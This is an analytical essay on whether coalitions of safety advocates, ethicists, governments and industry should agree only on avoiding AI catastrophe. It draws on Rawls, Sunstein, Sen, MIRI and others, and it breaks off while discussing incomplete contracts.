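# Avoiding catastrophe as the only shared goal of broad AI coalitions

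## What it means to agree only on avoiding catastrophe

People who build, study and make laws about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how capable it will become, which of its harms matter most, who should control it, and whether anyone should build the most powerful versions at all. Many of them could still agree that AI must not cause a catastrophe. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a view, held by some in the field, that preventing powerful AI from "killing every human" is too thin a goal to provoke controversy, because everyone has a reason to avoid dying. If that is right, safety advocates, national governments, AI ethicists and companies could cooperate on this goal while disagreeing about the rest.

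Catastrophe here means human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or mass death. People dispute whether extreme concentration of power also counts, and much of the agreement's value depends on the answer.

### Minimal and fuller criteria

A success criterion is a standard for judging whether the arrival of advanced AI went well. The minimal criterion requires only that AI cause no catastrophe. A fuller criterion also requires, for example, fairness, democratic control or a flourishing future.

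The philosopher William MacAskill draws nearly the same line in *Better Futures* (2025), separating "Surviving", which means avoiding extinction or permanent disempowerment in the near term, from "Flourishing", the quality of the future if humanity survives. He then puts rough numbers on both. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, and that if it survives, its future will on average be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk to survival would add a 20% chance of a future worth 10% of the best feasible value, a gain of 2%. Raising the quality of the future to 100% while leaving the risk unchanged would add 90% of that value with 80% probability, a gain of 72%. On these figures, the shortfall in quality is 36 times as large a problem as the risk to survival.

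The inputs are MacAskill's estimates, and he thinks the larger problem is probably also harder to address. The calculation also assumes that the value of a whole future can be expressed as a percentage, which many people will not accept. Still, it makes the difference between the two kinds of criterion easy to see. A future worth a tenth of what it could have been passes the minimal test, just as a future worth the full amount does.

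In one imagined outcome, humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI. No plague or war follows, the machines do what their owners tell them, and one company or state controls every advanced AI system on Earth.

This is a success by the minimal criterion, because nobody died and humans are still in control, if only a few of them. It would be a failure only if extreme concentration of power were itself a catastrophe, and that is hard to settle under MacAskill's scheme. He lists reducing the risk of human concentration of power as work on Flourishing, so the monopoly would be a defect in a future that had survived. But he also defines Surviving as avoiding a near-total loss of value, and a cruel enough tyranny would be such a loss.

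The monopoly does less well under criteria that require more than avoiding catastrophe, though the results and the reasons for them vary. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Teubner, 2026) proposes human flourishing as a primary success criterion for AI, meaning that lives, relationships, communities and their surroundings are good. A generous monopolist might do well on that measure, since people could be healthy, comfortable and on good terms with their neighbours. Teubner adds safeguards that are sensitive to distribution and "non-compensatory", meaning that a gain in one respect does not make up for a serious loss in another. Whether the monopoly passes then depends on whether political powerlessness counts as such a loss. It fails a democratic criterion however pleasant life is, because nobody outside the controlling organisation has a say.

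A third standard requires more than survival but less than a complete picture of the good society. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* calls it "viatopia", a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. Its provisional ingredients include material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, a wide range of futures still open, and public deliberation in which better arguments win out over time. A single owner of all advanced AI could supply the abundance and the low risk, but the range of futures would stay open only as long as the owner wanted it to.

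People can all want more than survival without wanting the same thing, which is much of the appeal of asking them to agree only on avoiding catastrophe.

### The open choices

An agreement on the minimal criterion leaves at least six large questions unsettled. These are the open choices:

- who controls advanced AI, whether a company, a government, several of each or some international body
- how people share the gains, both within countries and between the countries that build AI and those that do not
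- which values developers give to AI systems, and who picks them
- what military use of AI states allow themselves
- whether AI systems have moral standing, so that it would be possible to wrong them
- whether anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks

Most of these reappear in MacAskill's plan for making the future better, which covers preventing autocracy, governing the development of superintelligence, choosing the values of AI systems and deciding on AI rights. The idea that AIs could have moral standing is common among AI experts, though it may look eccentric. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 57% agreed that future AIs may deserve moral consideration for their own sake, with similar support among safety researchers, academics and people in industry.

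How open some of these choices are depends on what one believes about the facts. Someone who expects any superintelligence to escape human control will think the minimal criterion already forbids building one, while someone who thinks engineers can make it safe will think the criterion leaves the choice open. Both can sign the same statement about avoiding catastrophe and take it to commit them to opposite policies. Military use raises a milder form of the same difficulty, since a system with a role in launching nuclear weapons is much closer to causing mass death than one that helps plan supply convoys.

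### The four groups

*Safety advocates* are people whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI. They want an agreement that puts enforceable limits on the most dangerous development, in every country that matters, before the dangerous systems exist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing American safety organisation, holds one of the strictest positions in this group. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), which compares three visions of AI, describes MIRI as calling for global coordination and for governments to halt AI development or regulate it strictly. Safety advocates fear that companies and governments will race each other to build AI, and that ethicists will dismiss their concerns and direct political effort towards lesser harms while catastrophe approaches.

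*AI ethicists* are people mainly concerned with justice, rights and power in how companies and governments build and use AI now. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) lists bias, misinformation, privacy, intellectual property and energy use among their usual subjects. They want an agreement that makes developers answer for harm that is already happening. They fear that talk of extinction will draw attention and money away from that harm, and even help the companies causing it to recruit staff. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which *The Stories We Govern By* uses as its example, neither fears AI as an existential threat nor celebrates it as an engine of growth, so it is unlikely to join a coalition whose only shared belief is that AI is an existential threat.

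*National governments* want protection from disasters that begin at home or abroad, income from a strong AI industry, and freedom of action for their armed forces. Their strongest reason to fear an agreement is that a rival might sign it and cheat. They also have reason to be wary of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, once the state depends on technology that a private firm controls. The other three groups all need governments because only governments can turn an agreement into law.

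*Industry* includes frontier developers, their suppliers and their investors. Companies can accept a rule that binds every competitor equally and leaves the product on sale. They fear a halt and open-ended liability for every smaller harm. The investor Marc Andreessen gives the boldest version of the industry view in *The Stories We Govern By*. He calls AI the ultimate catalyst for human flourishing and says society should unleash it. MacAskill also uses the word "flourishing", but his list of useful measures includes slowing the intelligence explosion, the stage at which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. Andreessen does not speak for everyone in the industry. In the expert survey, only 17% agreed that safety work slows progress and wastes time, and 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned with catastrophic risks, again across all the groups. But being concerned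 commits people to little, and the survey did not ask respondents what they would give up to act on that concern.

The division between ethicists and safety advocates is partly a stereotype. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace its recent prominence to events like the open letter of March 2023. In that letter, the safety organisation Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training the largest models. More than 30,000 people signed it, and other researchers criticised it for dwelling on speculative risks while the industry was already doing harm. In the caricature that followed, ethicists care about present injustice and safety advocates care about future extinction.

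Bristow and colleagues find real underlying differences between AI safety advocates and AI ethicists. The deepest is probably that safety advocates generally expect continued progress to produce autonomous systems nobody can control, while ethicists generally think this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Their values also differ. Safety research tends to prioritise protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research tends to prioritise the people who bear the heaviest burdens today. But both camps want stronger regulation and support many of the same proposals. They also worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and doubt that technology companies usually take their responsibilities seriously. Many people belong to both camps or to neither.

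Much of the ill feeling comes from assuming that attention is fixed, so that any attention one side gains is lost to the other. Häggström reports two early checks on this assumption. Grunewald found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially over the rest of 2023 after that spring's extinction warnings. In an experiment, Friedrich found that reading about safety concerns made people more willing to support work on ethical problems. Other events in 2023 may have contributed to the rise Grunewald found, and two studies do not settle the question. Häggström also acknowledges that he mostly sympathizes with the safety side. Still, the results are evidence against the confident claim that safety warnings draw attention away from AI ethics.

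### Three kinds of agreement

Political and legal theory offers three models of the sort of agreement these four groups would have if they reached one. The models differ in what holds the parties together.

The simplest form of such an agreement is a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), the American philosopher John Rawls illustrates the term with a treaty between two states whose aims conflict. They draft the terms so that neither would gain by breaking them and everybody knows this. Each state then keeps the treaty out of national interest, including its interest in a reputation for keeping treaties. But each remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

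Rawls wanted something sturdier for a democracy whose citizens will never share a religion or a philosophy. In an overlapping consensus, people with different world views endorse the same principles, each for their own moral reasons. His model case has three parties. One is a religious believer whose faith itself leads to toleration. Another follows the liberal philosophy of Kant or Mill and derives the same liberties from an ideal of autonomy or individuality. The third has no complete system, but thinks that the political values at stake normally outweigh any values that conflict with them.

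To tell the two apart, Rawls asks what happens when power shifts. If one party grew strong enough to get its way without the others, would it still support the arrangement? Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would not have. Both held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true faith and repress heresy, so toleration between them was a modus vivendi, and either side would have abandoned it on becoming dominant. In an overlapping consensus the dominant party keeps to the principles, because it believed in them all along. (Rawls also thought that a truce could grow into a consensus over generations.)

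Rawls's test also applies to AI, but a coalition's goal could pass it while every policy meant to support that goal fails. The people who run a company or a state with a commanding lead in AI still do not want to die, so the aim of avoiding extinction should survive almost any shift in power. Support for the burdensome measures that serve this aim is less secure. A leader may decide that it no longer needs the inspections, delays or limits on training that it accepted while its rivals were close behind.

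In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a kind of agreement that requires its members to share fewer convictions. People resolving legal disputes often agree on the result of a case, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement, and Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas have since applied the idea to AI policy.

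The minimal criterion fits Sunstein's model better for extinction, which a utilitarian, a priest and a general can all oppose without comparing reasons, than for catastrophe in general. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreements on particular practices from agreements on abstract formulations such as "freedom of speech", which people can write into a constitution while disagreeing about what it protects. "No extinction" names a particular outcome, but "no catastrophe" is closer to an abstract formulation because people dispute when concentrated power counts as a catastrophe. The parties may discover what they disagree about only when they have to apply it.

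Like Rawls's overlapping consensus, a coalition against catastrophe need not rest on fear alone. Its members can each have moral grounds for thinking it wrong to let everyone die, and those grounds can differ, as in Rawls's model case. But the coalition lacks the shared conception of justice that was the object of Rawls's consensus. That conception included basic rights, liberties and opportunities, a special priority for them over other social goals, and enough material means for every citizen to make use of them. Rawls spelled this out further as the rule of law, liberty of conscience, equal political rights, a free press, fair equality of opportunity and a fair share of material means. Several of these items bear directly on who controls advanced AI and who gains from it.

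Rawls (2005) also wanted the conception to be complete, which in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism* means that its values must give a reasonable answer to all, or nearly all, questions about constitutional essentials and basic justice. The minimal criterion is deliberately incomplete. An agreement only to avoid disaster has the form of an overlapping consensus, because people reach one conclusion from many premises, but it lacks the content.

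Its closer ancestor is Thomas Hobbes, whom Rawls brings in as a contrast. Hobbes wrote in a society torn apart by religious sects and warring interests. He appealed to the fear of death because he saw no other shared basis for political argument, and he was prepared to use it to justify obedience even to an absolute ruler. Rawls thought a consensus founded only on interests was bound to be fragile. In his later book *Justice as fairness*, Rawls (2001) calls a conception "political in the wrong way" when its framers design it as a workable compromise between existing political interests. A goal that people choose because no party will object to it comes close to that description. But Rawls was writing about the constitution of a single democracy, and a coalition of states, companies and campaigners may reasonably settle for less than a just constitution.

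Some critics thought that even Rawls had set too much aside. Sandel (1994), in a review also titled *Political Liberalism*, asked how Rawls could avoid the position of Stephen Douglas, the American senator who wanted national politics to take no side on slavery for the sake of peace. Rawls had at least a partial reply, because the equal liberties in his conception rule out slavery. An agreement on the minimal criterion contains no equal liberties, so its members could cite nothing in it against the single owner of all advanced AI.

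## The case for a minimal shared goal

People who would limit the agreement to avoiding catastrophe have several independent arguments. The simplest is that more parties will join if the agreement requires less, because they will have fewer reasons to refuse.

### Breadth

In a hypothetical negotiation, two governments, two frontier developers, a safety organisation and an ethics organisation consider a joint text, which fails unless all six accept the whole of it. Each party accepts a clause against causing catastrophe with probability 0.98, and any further clause, perhaps on liability or on sharing the gains, with probability 0.8. Every decision is independent of the others in this example, and the probabilities are only illustrative.

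Suppose six parties must all accept a text, and each independently accepts the first clause with probability 0.98 and any added clause with probability 0.8. The chance that all six accept the first clause alone is 0.98⁶, or about 0.89. Adding one clause multiplies this by 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, which lowers it to 0.23. Adding a second lowers it to 0.06. Any given party will probably accept an extra clause, but each extra clause cuts the chance that all six accept the text by about three quarters.

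Some of that collapse comes from requiring unanimity. A petition goes ahead with whoever signs it, and on the same figures the expected number of signatories falls only from 5.9 to 4.7 and then to 3.8. A treaty to stop the most dangerous development comes closer to requiring unanimity, because one absent superpower could build what the others had given up. The assumption that the parties decide independently matters as much. Parties that read the same news and hire the same lawyers will tend to like or dislike the same clauses. If all six always reacted the same way to the one extra clause, the chance of full agreement would be 0.71 instead of 0.23.

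In this model, a longer text never does better than a shorter one, however closely the parties' reactions match, because each party has to approve every clause on its own merits. Negotiators usually ask instead whether the whole text leaves them better off than no agreement, and they will accept a clause they dislike to get one they want.

The table gives an invented case. Each number is what a clause is worth to a party compared with no agreement, and a party signs when its total is above zero. In this example, the minimal clause comes with inspections, which industry sees as a drawback, and the ethicists expect the clause to draw attention away from their concerns.

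| | Safety advocates | AI ethicists | Government | Industry | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal clause with inspections | +5 | −1 | +2 | −1 | 2 |
| Liability for present harms | 0 | +4 | −1 | −2 | |
| One rulebook for every jurisdiction | −1 | −1 | +1 | +4 | |
| Total for minimal clause and liability | +5 | +3 | +1 | −3 | 3 |
| Total for all three clauses | +4 | +2 | +2 | +1 | 4 |

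The shortest text gets two signatures and the longest gets four, although every clause in the longest has two opponents. Combining clauses stops working when a group's objection to one clause outweighs anything it could gain from the others. If the ethicists valued the single rulebook at −10, because it would cancel stronger local laws, they would not sign any package containing it. Whether extra clauses widen or narrow a coalition therefore depends on how many of them are unacceptable to some group, and the signed statements of recent years are better evidence on that than any model. The 0.98 figure suits a sentence that commits its signatories to nothing, but it would be lower for one that put inspectors in data centres.

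### Agreement without shared reasons

Members of a coalition can want the same policy while disagreeing about why it is good. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, and *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes using it in AI policy. The proposal concerns two camps of researchers, one working on "near-term" problems such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and the other on the "long-term" arrival of far more capable systems. These camps correspond fairly well to today's AI ethicists and safety advocates.

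Stix and Maas first use historical cases to argue that experts who quarrel in public lose influence. In nanotechnology, a 2003 debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left the public with a caricature of the field, and Stix and Maas think its researchers missed a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California to set shared standards for recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s also did better. Their case is the closest to what Stix and Maas propose, because they largely agreed on concrete policy goals. They also built relationships with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Three chosen cases cannot establish a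 rule, and Stix and Maas are cautious about how much harm the nanotechnology quarrel did.

Stix and Maas then look at what divides the AI camps, and find less than the quarrels suggest. Some people see the failures of present systems as small versions of much worse failures to come, while others think that extrapolation is unwarranted. Stix and Maas concede that such differences over evidence may be hard to resolve. The other differences are about what is worth doing now, and they think people exaggerate these trade-offs. Surveillance and job losses affect how vulnerable a society will be when more dangerous systems arrive, and many such problems are likely to grow as the technology improves, so even someone who cares only about distant catastrophe has reason not to dismiss them as passing. Stix and Maas also expect current policy work to stay useful for longer than its critics assume, and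 doubt that many people deeply believe it is pointless to make policy today for machines nobody can yet describe.

An incompletely theorized agreement suits a dispute that looks intractable when the practical need is urgent. They suggest four places to try one:

- norms for publishing research that others could misuse, which one camp wants because of fraud and misinformation and the other because of the open development of advanced AI
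- international rules on military AI, where activists and lawyers from both sides had already worked together for years
- protection of public debate against AI-made disinformation, since both camps need a society that can make informed decisions
- limits on opaque tools for steering people's behaviour, which one camp associates with commercial surveillance and the other with "value lock-in", where one generation or party fixes its values on the future for good

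These projects do not all follow from the minimal criterion. Value lock-in, for instance, has more to do with concentrated power than with mass death. Stix and Maas defend agreement on whatever policies both camps want, and there may be many such policies.

Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, propose a longer shared agenda. They feared that the feud between AI ethicists and safety advocates was leaving technology lobbyists in Washington with little opposition. Their agenda has six parts: more AI expertise in government, a better science of measuring what AI systems can do, independent audits, a public system for tracking incidents, disclosure by developers, and clear liability for harm. To get audits started, they suggest that federal agencies require certification for at least some of the AI systems they buy, and that the government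 create a body to oversee the auditors, as it does for auditors of public companies. An ethicist can support an audit because it may find discrimination, and a safety advocate because it may find that a model can help design a pathogen. These different reasons will matter again when someone has to decide what the auditor tests for.

Stix and Maas admit that such an agreement is a stopgap and has other weaknesses. Because the parties never examine their differences, they don't know where the agreement will fail, and a change in the technology could split them without warning. Two camps that settle quickly on one policy may end the discussion that would have led both to a better policy. The approach also assumes that AI policy is urgent and that the underlying disputes will not resolve themselves soon, and others may contest both assumptions.

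The last warning from Stix and Maas is the most serious for an agreement only to avoid catastrophe. Parties may agree only on a phrase, such as a demand that developers be responsible, which hides their differences and leads to no action. Stix and Maas consider this the worst of both worlds and advise tying every agreement to a concrete policy. "AI must not cause a catastrophe" is equally vague until someone adds a test, a threshold or an inspector.

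Some campaigners for a united front make the stronger claim that present and future harms both come from a few companies, which make decisions that affect everyone with little oversight or opposition. In their view, these companies are responsible for bias, exploitation and hype if AI is a crude imitation of thought, and for the danger of extinction if it is close to superintelligence. Either way, the campaigners want to restrain the companies by slowing or stopping research into more powerful systems, and by using competition law, liability and control over computing power.

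This gives safety advocates and ethicists a common diagnosis, whereas Stix and Maas asked only for common policies. One objection is that the size of the harm still matters. If superintelligence is not coming, a reasonable person might think the benefits of AI outweigh its present harms and see no reason to halt research. The diagnosis also narrows the coalition. Companies will not join an alliance founded on the belief that they are the problem, and governments that count on AI for growth or weapons may hesitate. The coalition's members also cannot leave open the question of who should control advanced AI, since their whole complaint is about who controls it now.

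### A common threat

Rivals with little else in common have often fought on the same side. *The Coalition* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, uses that history to explain how a narrow agreement could hold. The team has proposed an international agreement, probably led by the United States and China, to halt the advance of AI capabilities until someone can develop superintelligence safely. People often ask why states would accept the sacrifice and work with their rivals. MIRI answers that states have to set aside old quarrels when they face a serious enough threat.

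Rivals have allied against a common enemy without first agreeing on what a good society would be. In 481 BC, Athens and Sparta put aside their rivalry to resist Persia. Russia and Japan were allies in the First World War nine years after fighting each other. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight the Japanese, and the United States and Iran fought on the same side against Islamic State in Iraq. Winston Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as he learned that Germany had invaded it.

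MIRI prefers this comparison to the more usual one with nuclear nonproliferation. Nonproliferation keeps an existing weapon away from new owners, whereas MIRI wants nobody, including the superpowers, to build superintelligence until it is safe to do so. It doubts that deterrence would be enough, because some powerful actors would run almost any risk for unlimited wealth and power. The wartime comparison also puts the cost of a halt in proportion. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual GDP, and MIRI expects a halt to cost far less.

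MIRI lists only cases in which a coalition formed. Judging how reliably a common threat unites rivals would also require cases in which it failed to. In several of the examples, the enemy had already invaded, so its intentions were clear. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, humanity may not survive a first attack that would make the danger equally clear. The enemy would also be something that members of the coalition had been trying to build, and that some still hoped to own.

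MIRI concedes that one could reasonably call the threat unclear, internal or impossible to defeat. It expects the threat to become clearer, hopefully before it is too late, and suggests picturing a data centre full of geniuses as a hostile foreign power. It also says that coalitions last only as long as the threat that unites them. That doesn't rule out a halt that its designers intend to be temporary. A coalition can also plan for what comes afterwards while the threat lasts, as the Allies did when they planned the postwar financial system at Bretton Woods during the war.

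But people can stop believing in a threat while it still exists. If a halt worked and nothing went wrong for years, a sceptical finance minister would find it hard to tell whether the halt had prevented a catastrophe or there had been nothing to fear.

### Survival first

Someone can think that fairness and democracy matter as much as survival and still want to deal with survival first, because people can redistribute wealth and rewrite constitutions only if they survive. So people with quite different views of what else a good outcome requires all have a reason to secure this minimal goal first.

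Convergence Analysis, a research group, calls the aim "existential security", meaning that the existential risk from AI is negligible, either permanently or for as long as people need to plan their future carefully. The risk must be negligible because even small risks accumulate. If the chance of catastrophe is a constant 1% each year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The group wants the expected time to failure to be several hundred or several thousand years. If the annual risk is constant, that time is one divided by the risk, so 500 years corresponds to a risk of 0.2% a year and an 18% chance of catastrophe within a century. At 5,000 years, the chance within a century is 2%.

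By this standard, a treaty that gets the world safely through the next decade is only a beginning. Although Convergence Analysis does not describe a flourishing future, its standard also goes beyond the minimal criterion by requiring that humanity keep its options open and not lock in a dystopian or even a mediocre future. The three routes it considers are a moratorium, "defensive acceleration" (developing the protective uses of AI faster than the dangerous ones), and an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system or AI-assisted agency with the power to enforce safety. An AI Leviathan could reduce the risk to almost nothing while closing off every option except the one it enforces, and the group names dystopian lock-in as one of its dangers.

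The philosopher Bernard Williams made a related point about politics in general, in an essay that Goodin and Pettit reprint in *Contemporary Political Philosophy*. He thought the "first" political question was how to secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation, because people cannot settle or even raise other political questions without some answer to it. He added that societies must keep answering this question, and that the answer must not recreate the dangers it is meant to remove. A state that ends disorder by terrorising some of its subjects has not solved the problem for those people. Williams held that a state owes everyone over whom it claims authority a justification that goes beyond its power to coerce them.

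His warning that the question never stays answered suggests that keeping AI safe is a permanent job. If it is, the other choices can't easily wait until humanity is safe, because that work may never be finished. The people doing it will settle some of those choices as they go.

### Moral minimalism in political theory

The American political theorist Judith Shklar wanted liberals to begin with the worst thing that politics does to people, which she took to be cruelty and the fear it inspires. In her essay "The Liberalism of Fear" (1989), which Kaufmann quotes in *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar*, she described this as an evil that "all of us know and would avoid if only we could".

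*Complacent and Conservative?* (Hall 2023) explains how Judith Shklar distinguished her liberalism of fear from two more hopeful kinds of liberalism. In one, which she associated with John Locke, citizens are sturdy enough to stand up for their natural rights. The other, John Stuart Mill's, values a free society because people develop in it. Shklar focused instead on the weak and the powerful. She argued that governments cause most of the fear that destroys freedom, that the poor and the weak usually suffer most when officials abuse their power, and that the inequality between rulers and ruled gives everyone some reason to be afraid. *Putting Public Cruelty First* (Invernizzi 2026) likewise describes her work as a project to limit public cruelty where institutions make some people much stronger than others.

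Shklar expected excessive concentrations of power to produce cruelty. Her remedy was to keep dividing political power, under the rule of law, with voluntary associations strong enough to check other powerful bodies. Her minimum therefore included how power is distributed, so her liberals could not agree to oppose cruelty and settle that question later.

She also knew that many people do not put cruelty first. Writing in Dissent, she observed that people who mostly agree about right and wrong may still rank the vices very differently. For someone who thinks in terms of sin, the worst vice is pride, because it rejects God and gives rise to all the others. Similarly, everyone might think a catastrophe terrible without agreeing that it is the worst thing that could happen.

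Critics on the left, such as Samuel Moyn and Katrina Forrester, see the liberalism of fear as a complacent Cold War creed that abandons equality and aims only to avoid tyranny. Hall replies that anyone who looks at present institutions from the position of the weak will find much to condemn. If he is right, a politics that starts from what to avoid can still be demanding.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made a different case for agreeing on what is wrong. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2009) points out that the Parisians who stormed the Bastille and Martin Luther King's campaigners wanted to remove injustices they could see, not to create a perfectly just world. He was arguing against philosophers, Rawls above all, who begin by working out what perfect justice requires. In an earlier essay, which Goodin and Pettit also include, he argued that the ideal is neither necessary nor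 sufficient for comparing real alternatives. People can compare Kanchenjunga with Mont Blanc without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain, and someone who thinks the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world might still rank a Gauguin above or below a Van Gogh.

Sen's best-known example has three children quarrelling over a flute. Only one can play it, another has no toys, and the third made it. Suppose a utilitarian prefers the player, then the child without toys, then the maker. An egalitarian prefers the child without toys, then the maker, then the player. A libertarian prefers the maker, then the player, then the child without toys. Sen's method keeps only the comparisons on which all the rankings agree, and here there are none.

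If the judges also consider smashing the flute, all three rank that option last. They now agree on three comparisons, because each would rather give the flute to any of the children than destroy it. But they still agree on nothing about who should have it. Similarly, an agreement that covers only catastrophe identifies the worst outcome without settling any of the choices that were already open.

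Sen expected the shared comparisons to cover much more than the single worst case. His examples include slavery, torture, endemic hunger and exclusion from medical care. He also thought people could condemn the same thing on several grounds without ranking them, as long as all the grounds led to the same verdict. One critic of the 2003 invasion of Iraq might object that the United Nations had not agreed, another that the government had misled its voters, and a third that the war would increase terrorism. Applied to AI, his method would cover every harm that all the parties want to prevent, and there is no reason to think that only catastrophes would qualify.

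One reply, Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), argues that shared comparisons may not be enough for some choices. Suppose a society could become more just in the long run only by sacrificing one generation for those that follow. Deciding whether to do so means weighing principles against one another, which the reply argues requires an ideal after all. A decades-long halt to AI would raise the same problem if it deprived people now alive of cures they would otherwise have had. Every party could rank extinction last and still have no agreed way to decide how much to give up to make it less likely.

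Philosophers have argued about how short a universal list of human rights must be. The writer Michael Ignatieff wanted to concentrate on bodily security, meaning protection from torture, beatings, killing, rape and assault, and he called this "the most we can hope for". He reasoned that people's beliefs differ so much that only a short list could win everyone's assent. The philosopher Joshua Cohen (2004) replied in *Minimalism About Human Rights* by separating two ideas that are easy to confuse.

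Cohen distinguishes substantive minimalism, which keeps the list of rights short, from justificatory minimalism, which defends the list without relying on any particular religion or philosophy, so that people can support it for their own reasons. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in discussions leading to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, described agreement on the rights "on condition that no one asks us why". The Declaration gives little justification for a long list of rights. In 1948 the United Nations rejected proposals to mention God or nature in it, but included rights to education, work and political participation.

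To draw up the list, Cohen would first work out standards that are reasonable for a world of people who disagree, then leave each tradition to find its own way of supporting them, even if it has to rethink itself. He rejects listing only what existing traditions already share, the procedure that would make Ignatieff's conclusion plausible. The Catholic Church, which once held that error has no rights, endorsed religious freedom at the Second Vatican Council by reinterpreting human dignity, an idea it had always taught. Cohen sketches similar routes for Islam and Confucianism. In the Confucian version, people can demand freedom from arbitrary arrest because they could not otherwise fulfil their duties to others.

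Cohen agrees that international standards should ask for less than full justice, because countries have a claim to govern themselves and reasonable people disagree about what justice requires. But self-government already demands some process that represents people's interests, so it cannot be a reason to protect only bodily security. Simpson (2021), in *Minimalism, Determinacy, and Human Rights*, defends a short list of rights on a different ground, that a theory of rights should give determinate answers. This argument would support the minimal criterion only if the criterion's central term were clearer.

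If Cohen is right, an agreement on avoiding catastrophe may owe its broad support less to its brevity than its supporters think. Utilitarians, priests and generals can sign it because they don't have to give their reasons, and a longer text wouldn't have to require reasons either. The supporters' best answer is that agreement on a longer text may take too long. The Catholic Church issued its declaration on religious freedom in 1965, seventeen years after the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. People who expect superintelligence in much less time than that may prefer the signatures they can get now.

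## The case that a minimal goal leaves the main choices to the powerful

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two frontier developers. The statement contained only the minimal goal, and critics quickly objected that the signatories would go on deciding everything else.

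Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, granted that a future AI system might go rogue and wipe out humanity, but thought other risks were as important and much more urgent. They argued that a reckless or malicious person could use AI to do such harm long before AI could do it alone. They also thought the greatest dangers of past technologies had come from people who controlled them and used them to gain power and wealth. In their view, the executives who signed the statement were best placed to do this with AI, and the rules those executives proposed against future rogue systems would strengthen their position. Lazar and colleagues called them "Prometheans" who wanted to profit from bringing people fire and also be trusted as the firefighters.

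They also argued that the signatories' obligations depended on when they expected the danger to arrive. Executives who believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Anyone who thought the danger would come only after a further scientific advance should give more weight to harms already happening. In either case, somebody should ask whether a democratic majority anywhere supported creating such systems at all.

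The second half of the dilemma has weakened since 2023. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter organised by employees of frontier developers, which warned that leading companies may be close to automating AI research. But it is as unclear as before who decides. Scott (2026), writing for Truthout, accepts that many of the signatories may be sincere and that coordinated restraint may be necessary, but finds nothing in the letter about who would decide when development must slow, what capability would trigger that decision, or who would oversee the companies.

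Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, made a related complaint about research. Companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current products. Lazar and Nelson thought the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and wanted to widen the field with a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a model together with the people and institutions around it. That November, Lazar helped organise a workshop where safety researchers met specialists in fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024).

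AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, makes the most direct attack on the idea of a goal nobody could oppose. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, its September 2025 position paper by Müller and Spielkamp, describes an "illusion of neutrality". Extinction looks neutral because almost everyone agrees that it is bad, but choosing it as the main concern directs attention to imagined catastrophes with enormous numbers attached, and away from harms that are harder to count. It also lets politicians look for a technical solution instead of arguing about trade-offs and winning democratic support. On this view, the broad support that minimalists count as an advantage is a reason for suspicion, since a goal may meet no opposition because it threatens nobody's interests.

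Müller and Spielkamp trace the illusion to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. They are right that even a small chance of extinction, multiplied by countless future generations, outweighs every present concern. But the minimal criterion doesn't need this arithmetic. MacAskill, a longtermist whom they criticise by name, points out that the American government values a statistical life at about $10 million. At that value, even counting only people alive today, Americans alone should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to remove a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all.

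### Control over what the agreement omits

The economists Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, started from the difficulty of writing a contract that covers every situation. A contract grants specific rights, and whoever owns the asset has the power to decide everything else, which they call the residual rights of control. If a publisher orders a fixed number of copies and the book sells unexpectedly well, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print more. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) reduces the matter to one question: "who has the right to decide about the missing things?"

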